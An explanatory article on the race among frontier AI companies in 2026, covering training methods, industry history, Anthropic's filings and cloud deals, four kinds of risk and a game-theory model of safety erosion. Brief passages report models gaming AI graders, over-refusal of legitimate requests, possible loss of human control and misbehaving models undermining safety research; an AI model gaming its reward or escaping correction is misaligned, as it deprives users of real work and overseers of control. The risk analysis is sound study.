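# Big technology companies' race to build learning machines, and how competition affects the risks

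## Who is competing and what they build

Google, Meta (the owner of Facebook), Microsoft and Amazon are competing with each other and with younger companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Together they spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it. Their products are learning machines, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules that a programmer writes. The best known are the chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The models behind them also write software, operate computers and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A frontier model is a general-purpose model about as capable as the best at the time, and a frontier company is one that trains such models.

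Many people inside and outside the industry call this contest a race. In a race, unlike in ordinary competition for customers, finishing first brings an extra reward, so every competitor has a reason to hurry. Hurrying can be dangerous here because the way companies build learning machines makes them slow to check for harmful behaviour.

### How companies make a learning machine

Developers of a language model start with a vast collection of web pages, books and computer code, which software cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). They also set up a neural network, a very large formula made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function to the next layer. These weights make up nearly all of the model's parameters, the numbers that training will set. Amazon's model Ergo, introduced on 1 December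 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for any one token (Shivam, *AI in 2026*, 2026).

At the start the weights are random and the output is noise. During training the network receives a stretch of text and produces a probability for every token that could come next. If it gave probability p to the token that in fact came next, the penalty, or loss, is −ln p. That is about 4.6 when p was 1 percent and about 0.7 when p was 50 percent. For each weight w, calculus then yields the slope ∂L/∂w, which is how fast the loss L would rise if that weight went up slightly. The computer moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction:

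w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the step size. After training on trillions of tokens, the network predicts text well. Predicting a chemistry textbook well requires some chemistry, so the network has learned a great deal besides grammar.

A network at this stage only continues text, so developers train it further with feedback to turn it into an assistant. People mark the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that score highly. For tasks with a checkable result, such as code that must pass a test, a program can do the scoring, and other AI models now do some of it too. All of these methods reward whatever scores well, which may differ from what the developer wanted. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a critical review of OpenAI's newest model, the blogger thezvi writes that the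 model seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, and often strays from what the user asked for. This is one commentator's impression, though it fits the way the training works.

Next, staff and sometimes outsiders test what the model can do and try to make it misbehave, for instance by asking for help with a weapon or posing as a person in distress. The developers adjust the model again, repeat the tests and eventually release it. Most companies keep the parameters on their own computers and sell access. Some publish them as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The company cannot recall the model once it is published.

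None of this gives the developers a text where they can look up what the model will do. An engineer can find the line in a bank's software that refuses a payment when the account is empty, but a trained network has no such line. Its behaviour arises from all the parameters together, and a single parameter affects many unrelated behaviours. Reading Ergo's parameters aloud at one per second would take about 35,000 years, and the reader would learn little about Ergo. Researchers in a field called interpretability can trace parts of what happens inside such networks, but their methods do not yet fully explain any large model.

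So developers have to run the model and watch what it does, which can be slow. Suppose a model fails dangerously in a fraction p of conversations. The chance of seeing no failure in n independent test conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when n is about 3/p. To rule out a failure rate of one in 100,000 with 95 percent confidence, testers therefore need about 300,000 conversations without a failure. At that rate, a product that handles 100 million conversations a day would fail dangerously 1,000 times a day. Skilled testers do better than random sampling by searching where failures are likely. But each round of adjustment can change the model's behaviour elsewhere, which makes earlier results less reliable, and testing a task that runs for hours takes hours. While this testing goes on, competitors are working on their own releases.

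### From an image contest to ChatGPT

In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a neural network in ImageNet, an annual contest for programs that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Each program had five guesses per photograph. The Toronto network missed the right label 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Most of the field had given up on neural networks, which were an old idea. The Toronto group had trained theirs in about a week on two video-game graphics chips, which suggested that more chips and more data would bring further gains.

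The three founded a company with no product, DNNresearch, and auctioned it. According to the journalist Cade Metz, the bidders were Google, Microsoft, the Chinese search company Baidu and a small London laboratory called DeepMind, and Google won with a bid of $44 million. Google announced the purchase in March 2013. That December, Facebook opened an AI laboratory under Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, and in January 2014 Google bought DeepMind too. Little more than a year after the ImageNet result, Google employed a good part of the small group who knew how to build such systems.

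Google's lead prompted the founding of OpenAI. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to the entrepreneur Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI regardless, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. (Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made the email public.) In December 2015 they founded OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory with Sutskever and others. Anyone who trusts themselves more than the current leader can reason as Altman did, and each newcomer who acts on that reasoning adds another competitor.

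Microsoft entered for similar reasons, though its worry was more commercial. In June 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed chief executive Satya Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates about OpenAI. Scott wrote that he had at first thought little of rivals' game-playing feats, but had become very worried when he looked at what Google was doing with language models. Microsoft had needed about six months to train its own version of one Google model because its computing equipment was inadequate, and he thought the company was years behind in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella forwarded the email to his finance chief to explain why he wanted a deal with OpenAI. In July Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which had set up a profit-making arm that spring to pay for computing. The email became public in 2024 through the US government's antitrust case against Google. Because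 it was private and written before the outcome was known, it is better evidence of motive than what executives later told interviewers.

OpenAI's models then grew quickly, and GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left at the end of that year. In 2021 he and several former colleagues founded Anthropic, with safety as their stated purpose. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT online for free, calling it a research preview. Google had comparable language models in its laboratories but had not released a similar product, and the hurried launches of 2023 followed.

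### The field at the end of 2026

Seven American companies now matter most. *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup on the technical blog TecAdmin, gives the November launch dates from the vendors' own pages. Shivam describes the wider business of most of the seven.

| Company | Models | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 4: Argon (October), Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon (10 to 18 November) | Designs its own chips, rents them to others, supplies models to Apple |
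| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (17 November) | Runs ChatGPT, plans a consumer device |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9 November) | Sells Claude directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft |
| Meta | Muse | Puts its assistant into social networks and smart glasses |
| xAI | Grok | Belongs to Musk's rocket company SpaceX |
| Microsoft | Seven MAI models (June) | Sells computing and office software, large shareholder in OpenAI |
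| Amazon | Nova, and the open-weight Ergo (1 December) | Largest cloud business, sells other companies' models beside its own |

Nvidia sells most of these companies their chips and has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Apple has stepped back from developing leading models. After delays to its own models, it announced in January 2026 that its future models would be based on Google's. Outside the United States, Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on 16 November, in the middle of the American launches.

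The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 models released since January, or roughly one a week, of which OpenAI released 14, Anthropic 12, Google 11 and Meta 7. Twelve of the 44 came out between 7 October and 18 November. Euronews' *OpenAI, Meta and xAI unleash flurry of new AI models this week* (2026) reported a similar cluster in July, when three companies launched models in the same week. Such counts include small, cheap models as well as flagships, so they overstate how often the most capable models improve. The leaders are also nearly level on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. According to thezvi, Claude Fable 5.2 leads at its most expensive setting, but the leading models tie at 62 points at the setting below it.

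A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI, which is still unlisted. Pritchard (2026), in *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, puts the foundation's share at 26 percent. That figure may date from the restructuring of October 2025, as the article's figure of 27 percent for Microsoft does. Microsoft, which had by then committed $13 billion to OpenAI according to the investor site Parameter, held 25 percent in June 2026 and 24 percent in September. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) reports, citing the technology site TechCrunch, that OpenAI is said to pay Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, though neither company has confirmed the figure. Together with OpenAI's bills for computing, that brought Microsoft $10 billion in one quarter. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, points out that this is about 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue and more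 than it earned from Xbox or from search and advertising.

Amazon, which competes with Microsoft for cloud customers, has also invested in OpenAI. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* announced $110 billion of new investment, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Amazon's investment bought it roughly 5 percent of OpenAI, according to a Financial Times estimate cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

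Amazon and Google both own large stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, beating the record of $75 billion that SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) describes it as the first publicly traded frontier AI company, which is true only if one excludes larger groups that also train frontier models, such as Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and SpaceX. After the sale, Amazon owns 14.7 percent of Anthropic and Google 13.7 percent, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026) reports from the company's filing. Amazon also kept convertible notes, and Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30%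 Anthropic после IPO* calculates from TechCrunch's reporting that full conversion could have raised its share to 23.8 percent. Microsoft and Nvidia bought shares in a private sale alongside the listing.

Google, then, owns about a seventh of Anthropic, whose flagship model appeared one day before Google's own. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, sees such stakes as hedges that let a firm profit from a rival's success if its own models disappoint, and that keep competitors from having the rival to themselves. Cross-ownership may do little to calm the race. A shareholder in both contestants gains less when one overtakes the other, but the big investors have little say over Anthropic's pace, and Amazon's and Google's shares carry no votes. A company owned by the founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, although the founders own only about 10 percent of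 the stock, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust has the right to elect a majority of the board. Anthropic has also promised to buy or lease about $900 billion of computing, much of it from these investors, and can pay for it only if its sales keep growing.

### Four kinds of risk

Competition may affect four kinds of harm differently. The first is harm to users, as when a chatbot encourages someone's delusions or keeps a teenager talking through the night. The second is misuse, in which someone deliberately uses a system against third parties, for example to write malicious software or plan a biological attack. The third is accidents, in which a system acting on its own does damage nobody intended. For example, a model told to free up disk space might delete a hospital's records. The fourth is loss of human control, in which people can no longer correct or switch off a system that pursues its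 own ends. This is the most speculative of the four and potentially the worst.

Legitimate and harmful requests can be hard to tell apart, so safeguards against misuse also block some legitimate work. Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms. Fable 5.2 has the full set of safeguards, while Mythos 5.2 has fewer in cybersecurity and biology and goes mainly to organisations that Anthropic has verified. TecAdmin reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55 percent fewer legitimate requests than its predecessor did. Blocking a legitimate request protects nobody and annoys a paying customer, so competition gives a company good reason to block fewer of them, and some reason to accept a little more misuse in exchange.

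Others divide the subject differently. On the day of the listing, Amodei named misuse, economic disruption and the loss of control over powerful systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), sorts risks by cause into misuse, misalignment (a system pursues goals that differ from what people intended) and systemic risks, such as mass unemployment, that arise from the spread of AI through society. It lists competitive pressure separately, alongside corporate indifference and failures of coordination, as one of the "risk amplifiers", conditions that make every other danger more likely and more severe. That seems right, because competition does harm, if at all, by making one of the other dangers worse.

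In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks for the years 2025 to 2030 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Their paper, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers, over three rounds in this case. On the assumption that companies and governments carry on as before, competitive dynamics scored 3.49, tied for the highest score with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On average, the experts saw a 16.6 percent chance that competitive dynamics would lead to catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They thought the chance would fall to 7 percent if companies and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

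That is one of the largest falls in the study, and it may mean that experts consider the race easier to remedy than most risks. It may also mean only that a risk rated high has further to fall, and Saeri and colleagues say they cannot separate these explanations with their study design. They add that the percentages are beliefs, not measured frequencies. The estimates also depend on the threshold for catastrophe. In forecasting tournaments where the word applied only to events killing 800 million people, estimates were below half a percent by 2030. When all the experts, not only those with relevant expertise, picked the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics did not make the top five.

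The experts read a description of competition by AI developers "or state-like actors", so their answers mix rivalry between companies with rivalry between governments. It also presented this competition as increasing the risk that developers release unsafe systems. Because the experts read this claim before rating the severity of competitive dynamics, their ratings cannot count as independent support for it.

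The experts agreed more closely on responsibility. For nearly all the risks, they assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments and regulators. They assigned much less to the firms that supply computing power, which they also judged to be among the least exposed to harm. Google, Microsoft and Amazon both develop general-purpose models and supply computing power.

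## What a company gains by leading and loses by waiting

For years outsiders could only guess what a leading model earns, because Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta report their AI business inside the results of much larger groups, and OpenAI and Anthropic were private. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public, and amended a week later. One company's accounts cannot represent the whole industry, but they give figures for what a strong model brings in and what the company must pay while it waits.

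### What a strong model brings in

Anthropic's revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times the figure for a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Roughly 80 percent came from businesses that pay by usage, Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Many of these customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. A programmer who hears that a rival's model writes better code can switch to it the next day. Sales should therefore rise quickly after Anthropic releases a good model and fall quickly after a competitor does.

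Anthropic's third quarter is weak evidence that money follows the best model, because a shortage of computing capacity would have slowed the company's growth however good its models were. Its revenue grew by 47 percent, to $16.96 billion, after growing by about 140 percent in the second quarter, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). thezvi attributes much of the slowdown to a period when people disliked several of Anthropic's models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. But customers also wanted more computing than Anthropic could supply, and it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at well above its usual rates, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* describes.

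Google, Amazon and Microsoft can profit from a leading model that they did not build. Businesses can buy Claude through their existing cloud accounts with these companies, which bill the customer, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. Hindustan Times reports that this route brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, and that Anthropic's fees to partners, including the cloud companies, rose by $2.7 billion. A cloud company also hopes that a customer who comes for the model will move its databases and other software to the same cloud. That gives the company a reason to offer the best models, including those of its competitors.

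For consumer products, being the default can matter more than being the best. Google's antitrust trial revealed that it paid $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine in browsers and on phones, because few people change the default. Google now puts Gemini into its search page and Android phones, and Microsoft puts its assistant Copilot into Windows and Office. In September 2025 the judge in the search case, Amit Mehta, barred Google from exclusive distribution deals, including deals for the Gemini app, to prevent it from extending its dominance in search to chatbots.

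A default assistant only has to be good enough that people don't look for another. Anthropic owns no phone operating system, search engine or office suite, so having the best model is worth more to it than to Google or Microsoft. Those two mainly need to avoid falling visibly behind, which happened to Apple before it turned to Google's models.

A lead also helps with hiring, since strong researchers like to work with the best models and plenty of chips. A company that is behind can offer money instead. In June 2025, after a lukewarm response to its Llama 4 models, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new laboratory. That month Altman said on a podcast that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that only a few senior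 people could get such sums and that the terms were more complicated than a signing bonus. Altman had a motive to make Meta look desperate, but the New York Times later reported a package of about $250 million over four years for one 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke.

Such pay can be rational. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion, about two thirds of its computing costs, on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. A researcher who found a way to do the same work with 5 percent less computing would have saved about $300 million in those six months. Anthropic had only about 5,300 employees at the end of September and took in more than $6.6 million per employee over the preceding year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

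California, where most of these companies have their main offices or laboratories, does not enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. A company that hires a researcher from the leader also gains some idea of how the leader's models work, which makes any lead harder to keep.

### Whether the first takes most of the prize

This competition would become a race if leading at some decisive moment could bring a company an extra reward, permanent control of most of the market or most of the power.

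So far no company has led for long. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, counted 17 changes of lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by roughly four months, so a company that charges for access has about that long before people can run something of similar quality on rented chips. The true lag may be longer, because some developers train their models to do well on the benchmarks used to measure it, and because closed companies may have better unreleased models.

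Prices have fallen too. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on a widely used knowledge test fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, costs about 40 percent less per task than Opus 5. A firm with a secure monopoly would have little need to pass such savings on to customers.

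Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, and 66 cents after partner fees and marketing are also subtracted. A year earlier, the figures were 12 cents and 2 cents. Customers evidently pay a good deal extra for a model near the top, even though the leader keeps changing. Anthropic then spends most of what it keeps on research for the next model.

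Companies are no less hurried when the lead changes often. If a new model will be the best for only seven weeks, a company that holds it back for six while rivals carry on may lose most of its time at the top. The prize is smaller than in a winner-takes-all contest, but a short delay can destroy a larger share of it. Whether the loss is that large depends on how many customers leave during the delay and whether they come back.

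Some customers stay with a supplier because changing models takes effort. Over a year, companies write instructions, tests and security rules around a particular model, and all of these need work when the model changes. More than half of Anthropic's larger customers now use both its developer platform and at least one of its own applications, up from around 30 percent at the end of 2025, Financial Express reports. Existing customers spend about nine times as much as they did a year ago. That increase shows how fast their use has grown, but it is little evidence of whether they would stay if a rival offered something better.

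Long contracts are a more direct measure of loyalty, and by that measure Anthropic looks weaker. It offers large customers a discount if they commit to a minimum amount of spending over several years. According to Kahn, customers had about $10.8 billion of these commitments outstanding in June, less than Anthropic's revenue in that quarter alone.

Default placement gives Google and Microsoft a firmer hold on users, since they can reach billions of people without persuading them to install anything. But this advantage comes from products they built years ago and would protect them even if they released their best models a few months late, so it gives them little reason to race.

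The strongest argument that leading brings a lasting advantage is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same with little or no human work. thezvi concludes from a close reading of Anthropic's S-1 that this is the company's core business plan. Anthropic calls it "closing the loop" and tells investors that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

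A little mathematics shows when a lead would grow. Suppose two companies improve along the same curve and one is four months behind. Write x for the capability of the leader's model, on some imagined scale, and suppose that x grows in proportion to itself:

dx/dt = g·x

If capability grows exponentially, doubling every four months, a company that is four months ahead always has a model twice as capable as its follower's. The follower still reaches the leader's present level four months later, so the leader's head start never gets longer.

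Now suppose that each improvement speeds up research by more than that, for example:

dx/dt = g·x²

The solution is x = 1/(g·(T − t)), which grows without limit as the time t approaches a date T. With time in months, the leader's model is 1 + 4/(T − t) times as capable as the follower's, which is 1.5 times eight months before T and five times one month before. Shortages of chips, electricity and time for experiments would halt any real company well before its model's capability became infinite, but a modest lead could have become enormous by then.

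For the first company to take most of the gains, AI research would have to follow something like the second curve, and the leader would have to stop others from copying its methods, hiring its staff or learning from its models' answers. Nobody has shown that both conditions hold. Past leads have been short, which suggests that the conditions have not both held so far, but this is weaker evidence about a future in which models do most of the research. Companies that believe in such a future have a reason to hurry even if they are wrong.

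Anthropic also lists the loop among the dangers to its business. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its warning that its models increasingly do its research, "including our safety research", and that misbehaving models could undermine that work. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (Boston 25 News) describes a related admission that AI's contribution to research might push progress beyond the company's ability to evaluate and safeguard new models. Anthropic is thus telling investors that it must close the loop to compete and that its precautions may not keep up if it does. Companies list unlikely dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings don't show how likely Anthropic thinks these dangers are.

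### What waiting costs

The largest companies have already spent so much that waiting is expensive, regardless of what they would gain by leading. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 percent more than in 2025, according to a Financial Times count after their first-quarter results. In July, Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion, and Alphabet raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion. Capital spending includes other long-lived assets, such as Amazon's warehouses, but data centres and chips account for most of the growth.

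Chips lose value whether or not anyone uses them, because better ones keep arriving. If a company writes off $100 billion of chips over five years, the chips lose $20 billion of value a year, or about $2.3 billion in six weeks, so the company has a strong reason to keep them in use.

Anthropic rents most of its computing, so its costs are mainly promises to pay suppliers. Press reports gave very different totals. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, used the first filing to estimate between $542 billion and $567 billion, while MarketWatch counted up to $807 billion on the same day. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains that Anthropic had redacted the total in that version of the filing, and that MarketWatch's figure combined firm commitments with possible spending.

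Anthropic's amended IPO filing put its spending commitments at $895.4 billion, with about $70 billion due within 12 months, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. The total excludes some plans that have no fixed price, including another $125 billion to $150 billion for Google-designed chips.

Anthropic usually books computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it has to guess how much business it will have by then. If it books too little, it has to turn customers away or pay high prices for short-term capacity, as it did in 2026. Booking too much could be worse. In a podcast early that year, Amodei said that a company that bought computing for tenfold growth but grew only fivefold would go bankrupt.

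Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year, so it would have to grow by about half just to cover those deals, before salaries. The company says in its S-1 that it must expand revenue rapidly to meet its commitments, but that it expects its growth to slow.

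Anthropic could therefore withstand a short delay far more easily than a lasting loss of customers. Most of its $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was an accounting charge that involved no cash payment. Anthropic had borrowed money with notes that lenders can exchange for shares, and the recorded cost of those notes rose with the company's value. It had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. Without a non-cash charge of about $2 billion for matching charitable donations, the third quarter would also have shown an operating profit.

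Anthropic's stock market listing added to a large reserve. The company sold its shares at $83 each, above the range of $70 to $78 it had announced nine days before trading began. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that they opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at just over $97. Anthropic expected to receive about $79 billion from the public sale, and the private sale to suppliers raised $26 billion. Together with the $132 billion it held at the end of September, that makes about $237 billion, more than three times what it owes over the next 12 months.

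Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe and, according to Hindustan Times, that it would not bend to business pressure. The money makes a short delay possible, and the founders' votes protect them from impatient shareholders. But employees hold much of their wealth in Anthropic's shares and options, so a long fall in the share price would make it easier for Meta or OpenAI to hire them away.

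### Suppliers that are also investors and rivals

The table compares what Anthropic must pay the three big cloud providers with what they have invested in it. The figures come from the two filings, as Hindustan Times reported them.

| Company | Anthropic must spend at least | Investment in Anthropic | Competing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About $121 billion | About $23 billion, with $20 billion more if Anthropic meets targets | Gemini |
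| Amazon | About $110 billion | About $18 billion, with up to $15 billion more under conditions | Nova, Ergo |
| Microsoft | About $45 billion | Shares in the private sale, among others | MAI |

Google invests in Anthropic, which pays Google for chips and computing, and Google reports those payments as revenue. Critics call such arrangements circular deals because they can make demand look stronger than it is. Anthropic's spending commitments are several times larger than the investments, so most of the money will have to come from outside customers.

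In its S-1, Anthropic warns investors that its cloud suppliers can see its prices and computing needs, and may put their own needs first when chips are scarce. Forlini describes two defences. Anthropic has spent years on software that moves work between chips of different makes, which reduces its dependence on any one supplier. It has also started to lease data centres through partners, under a plan called Anthropic Direct, with $125 billion of rent over five years. Independence from its rivals therefore requires still more fixed spending, and more growth to pay for it.

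In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, published an earlier study of such ties, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. It covered Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and the deals of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The staff found that the developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud, and that the partners received sensitive technical and business information. They brought no charges, but worried that such terms could weaken competition by making it harder for developers to change clouds and for other companies to get computing and engineers. The same contracts can also speed up the race, because a developer that must spend billions on a rival's cloud is less free to slow down.

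SpaceX, which owns xAI, is an even more direct rival. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for access to its supercomputers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026), the two companies had expanded the deal by October, and the payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December.

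### What six weeks would cost

The SpaceX contracts allow a rough estimate of what a pause costs. At full delivery the rent is $37.2 billion a year, or about $715 million a week. A six-week pause, the length of Anthropic's own delay in training a model, would therefore cost about $4.3 billion in rent.

That would be wasted only if the chips stood idle. Write r for the weekly rent, n for the number of weeks and u for the fraction of the rent's value that the company recovers by giving the chips other work:

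wasted rent = r × n × (1 − u)

If other work recovers none of the value (u = 0), the waste is the full $4.3 billion. If it recovers three quarters, the waste falls to about $1.1 billion. Anthropic treats its computing as a single pool for training, research and customers, and has had more demand than it could serve, so u is probably high. The $4.3 billion is therefore the most this contract could add to the cost of the delay.

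Waiting also costs a company sales. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would have raised sales by 20 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, a six-week delay would cost about $1.6 billion in revenue. The loss would be smaller if customers merely postponed their spending and larger if they moved to a competitor for good. If every leading company waited for the same six weeks, few customers would have a better product to switch to, and this part of the cost would mostly disappear.

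The contract terms matter more in a longer pause. Anthropic's agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly impossible to cancel, so it must pay for the capacity even if it uses none. Either side can end the SpaceX contracts with 90 days' notice once their fixed periods run out in January and March 2027. Anthropic could then stop paying, but SpaceX would get the chips back and could use them to train Grok. After an unconfirmed report in November that Anthropic might let the deal lapse, Musk said SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back, though he expected the opposite.

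## A simple model of a race that erodes safety

A company that stops to test its model pays for computing it may not use, and may lose customers to a rival that did not stop. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled this trade-off in a few lines of algebra. They wrote the paper for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute two years before OpenAI was founded, so they had no record of frontier companies to draw on. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) credits them with the first formal account of a race to the bottom in AI, in which each competitor lowers its precautions because the others have lowered theirs or may do so.

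### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. The team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is

score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins the race. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

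Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds another's success. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A company can have a high e without any ill will, because it would earn little if a competitor won.

The number µ sets how much skill matters compared with recklessness. At µ = 1, dropping all precautions moves a team ahead by the full gap in skill between the weakest and strongest possible teams. At µ = 10, it moves the team ahead by only a tenth of that gap.

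Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own. Teams could reach it without calculating it if each kept reducing its precautions slightly in response to the others. They would not usually reduce them to zero, because a team that wins with no precautions causes a disaster. *Superintelligence 28 collaboration*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's later book, makes the same point about a passage that seems to treat precautions as having only drawbacks. If that were true, no team would take any, even without competitors.

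### When no team knows where it stands

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. All teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

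If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its score rises by ε, and it overtakes its best rival whenever it would otherwise have lost by less than ε. The team's capability is spread evenly over a range of length µ, so the chance of this is ε/µ. A rival's win is worth s(1 − e) to the team and its own win is worth s, so it gains se by overtaking. Its expected gain from the cut is therefore ε·se/µ.

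The cut also has a cost. With probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and its AI is now more likely to fail by ε, so the expected cost is ε/n. Teams keep cutting while the gain exceeds the cost, and they stop when the two are equal:

se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If µ is at least en, a team gains nothing by cutting safety, even when safety is complete, so every team chooses s = 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s, which is 1 − µ/(en) when µ is below en and zero otherwise.

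For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1, safety is 0.5 and disaster follows half the time. Both teams would do better if both chose complete safety. Each would still win half the time, but a win would always be worth 1, so each team's expected payoff would double from 0.25 to 0.5. Neither team can bring this about alone, because if it chose complete safety, its rival would gain by choosing less.

### When teams know more

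Next, suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A strong team will probably win anyway, so by cutting safety it endangers a prize it was likely to get. A weak team has little to lose. Safety therefore rises with a team's capability x:

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), or 1 if x is larger than en − e + 1

To derive this formula from the same comparison of gain and cost, suppose s = kx for some constant k. A rival of capability y then has the score (1 − k)y. Scores are therefore closer together than capabilities, and a team that cuts safety by ε overtakes rivals who are up to ε/(1 − k) more capable. Setting gain equal to cost gives k·e(n − 1) = 1 − k, so k = 1/(en − e + 1).

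With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, each team chooses half its capability. Even the strongest possible team chooses only 0.5, which is what every team chose when it knew nothing, and all the others choose less. The winner's capability is 2/3 on average, its safety is 1/3, and the probability of disaster is 2/3. In general, the probability is

1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if µ is below en − e + 1

(en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise

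When every team knows every capability, the result depends on the gap Δ between the best two. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety below s − Δ, so winning would be worth less than s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore stays behind as long as s is no more than Δ/e, and the leader chooses the highest safety that keeps it there:

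s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e

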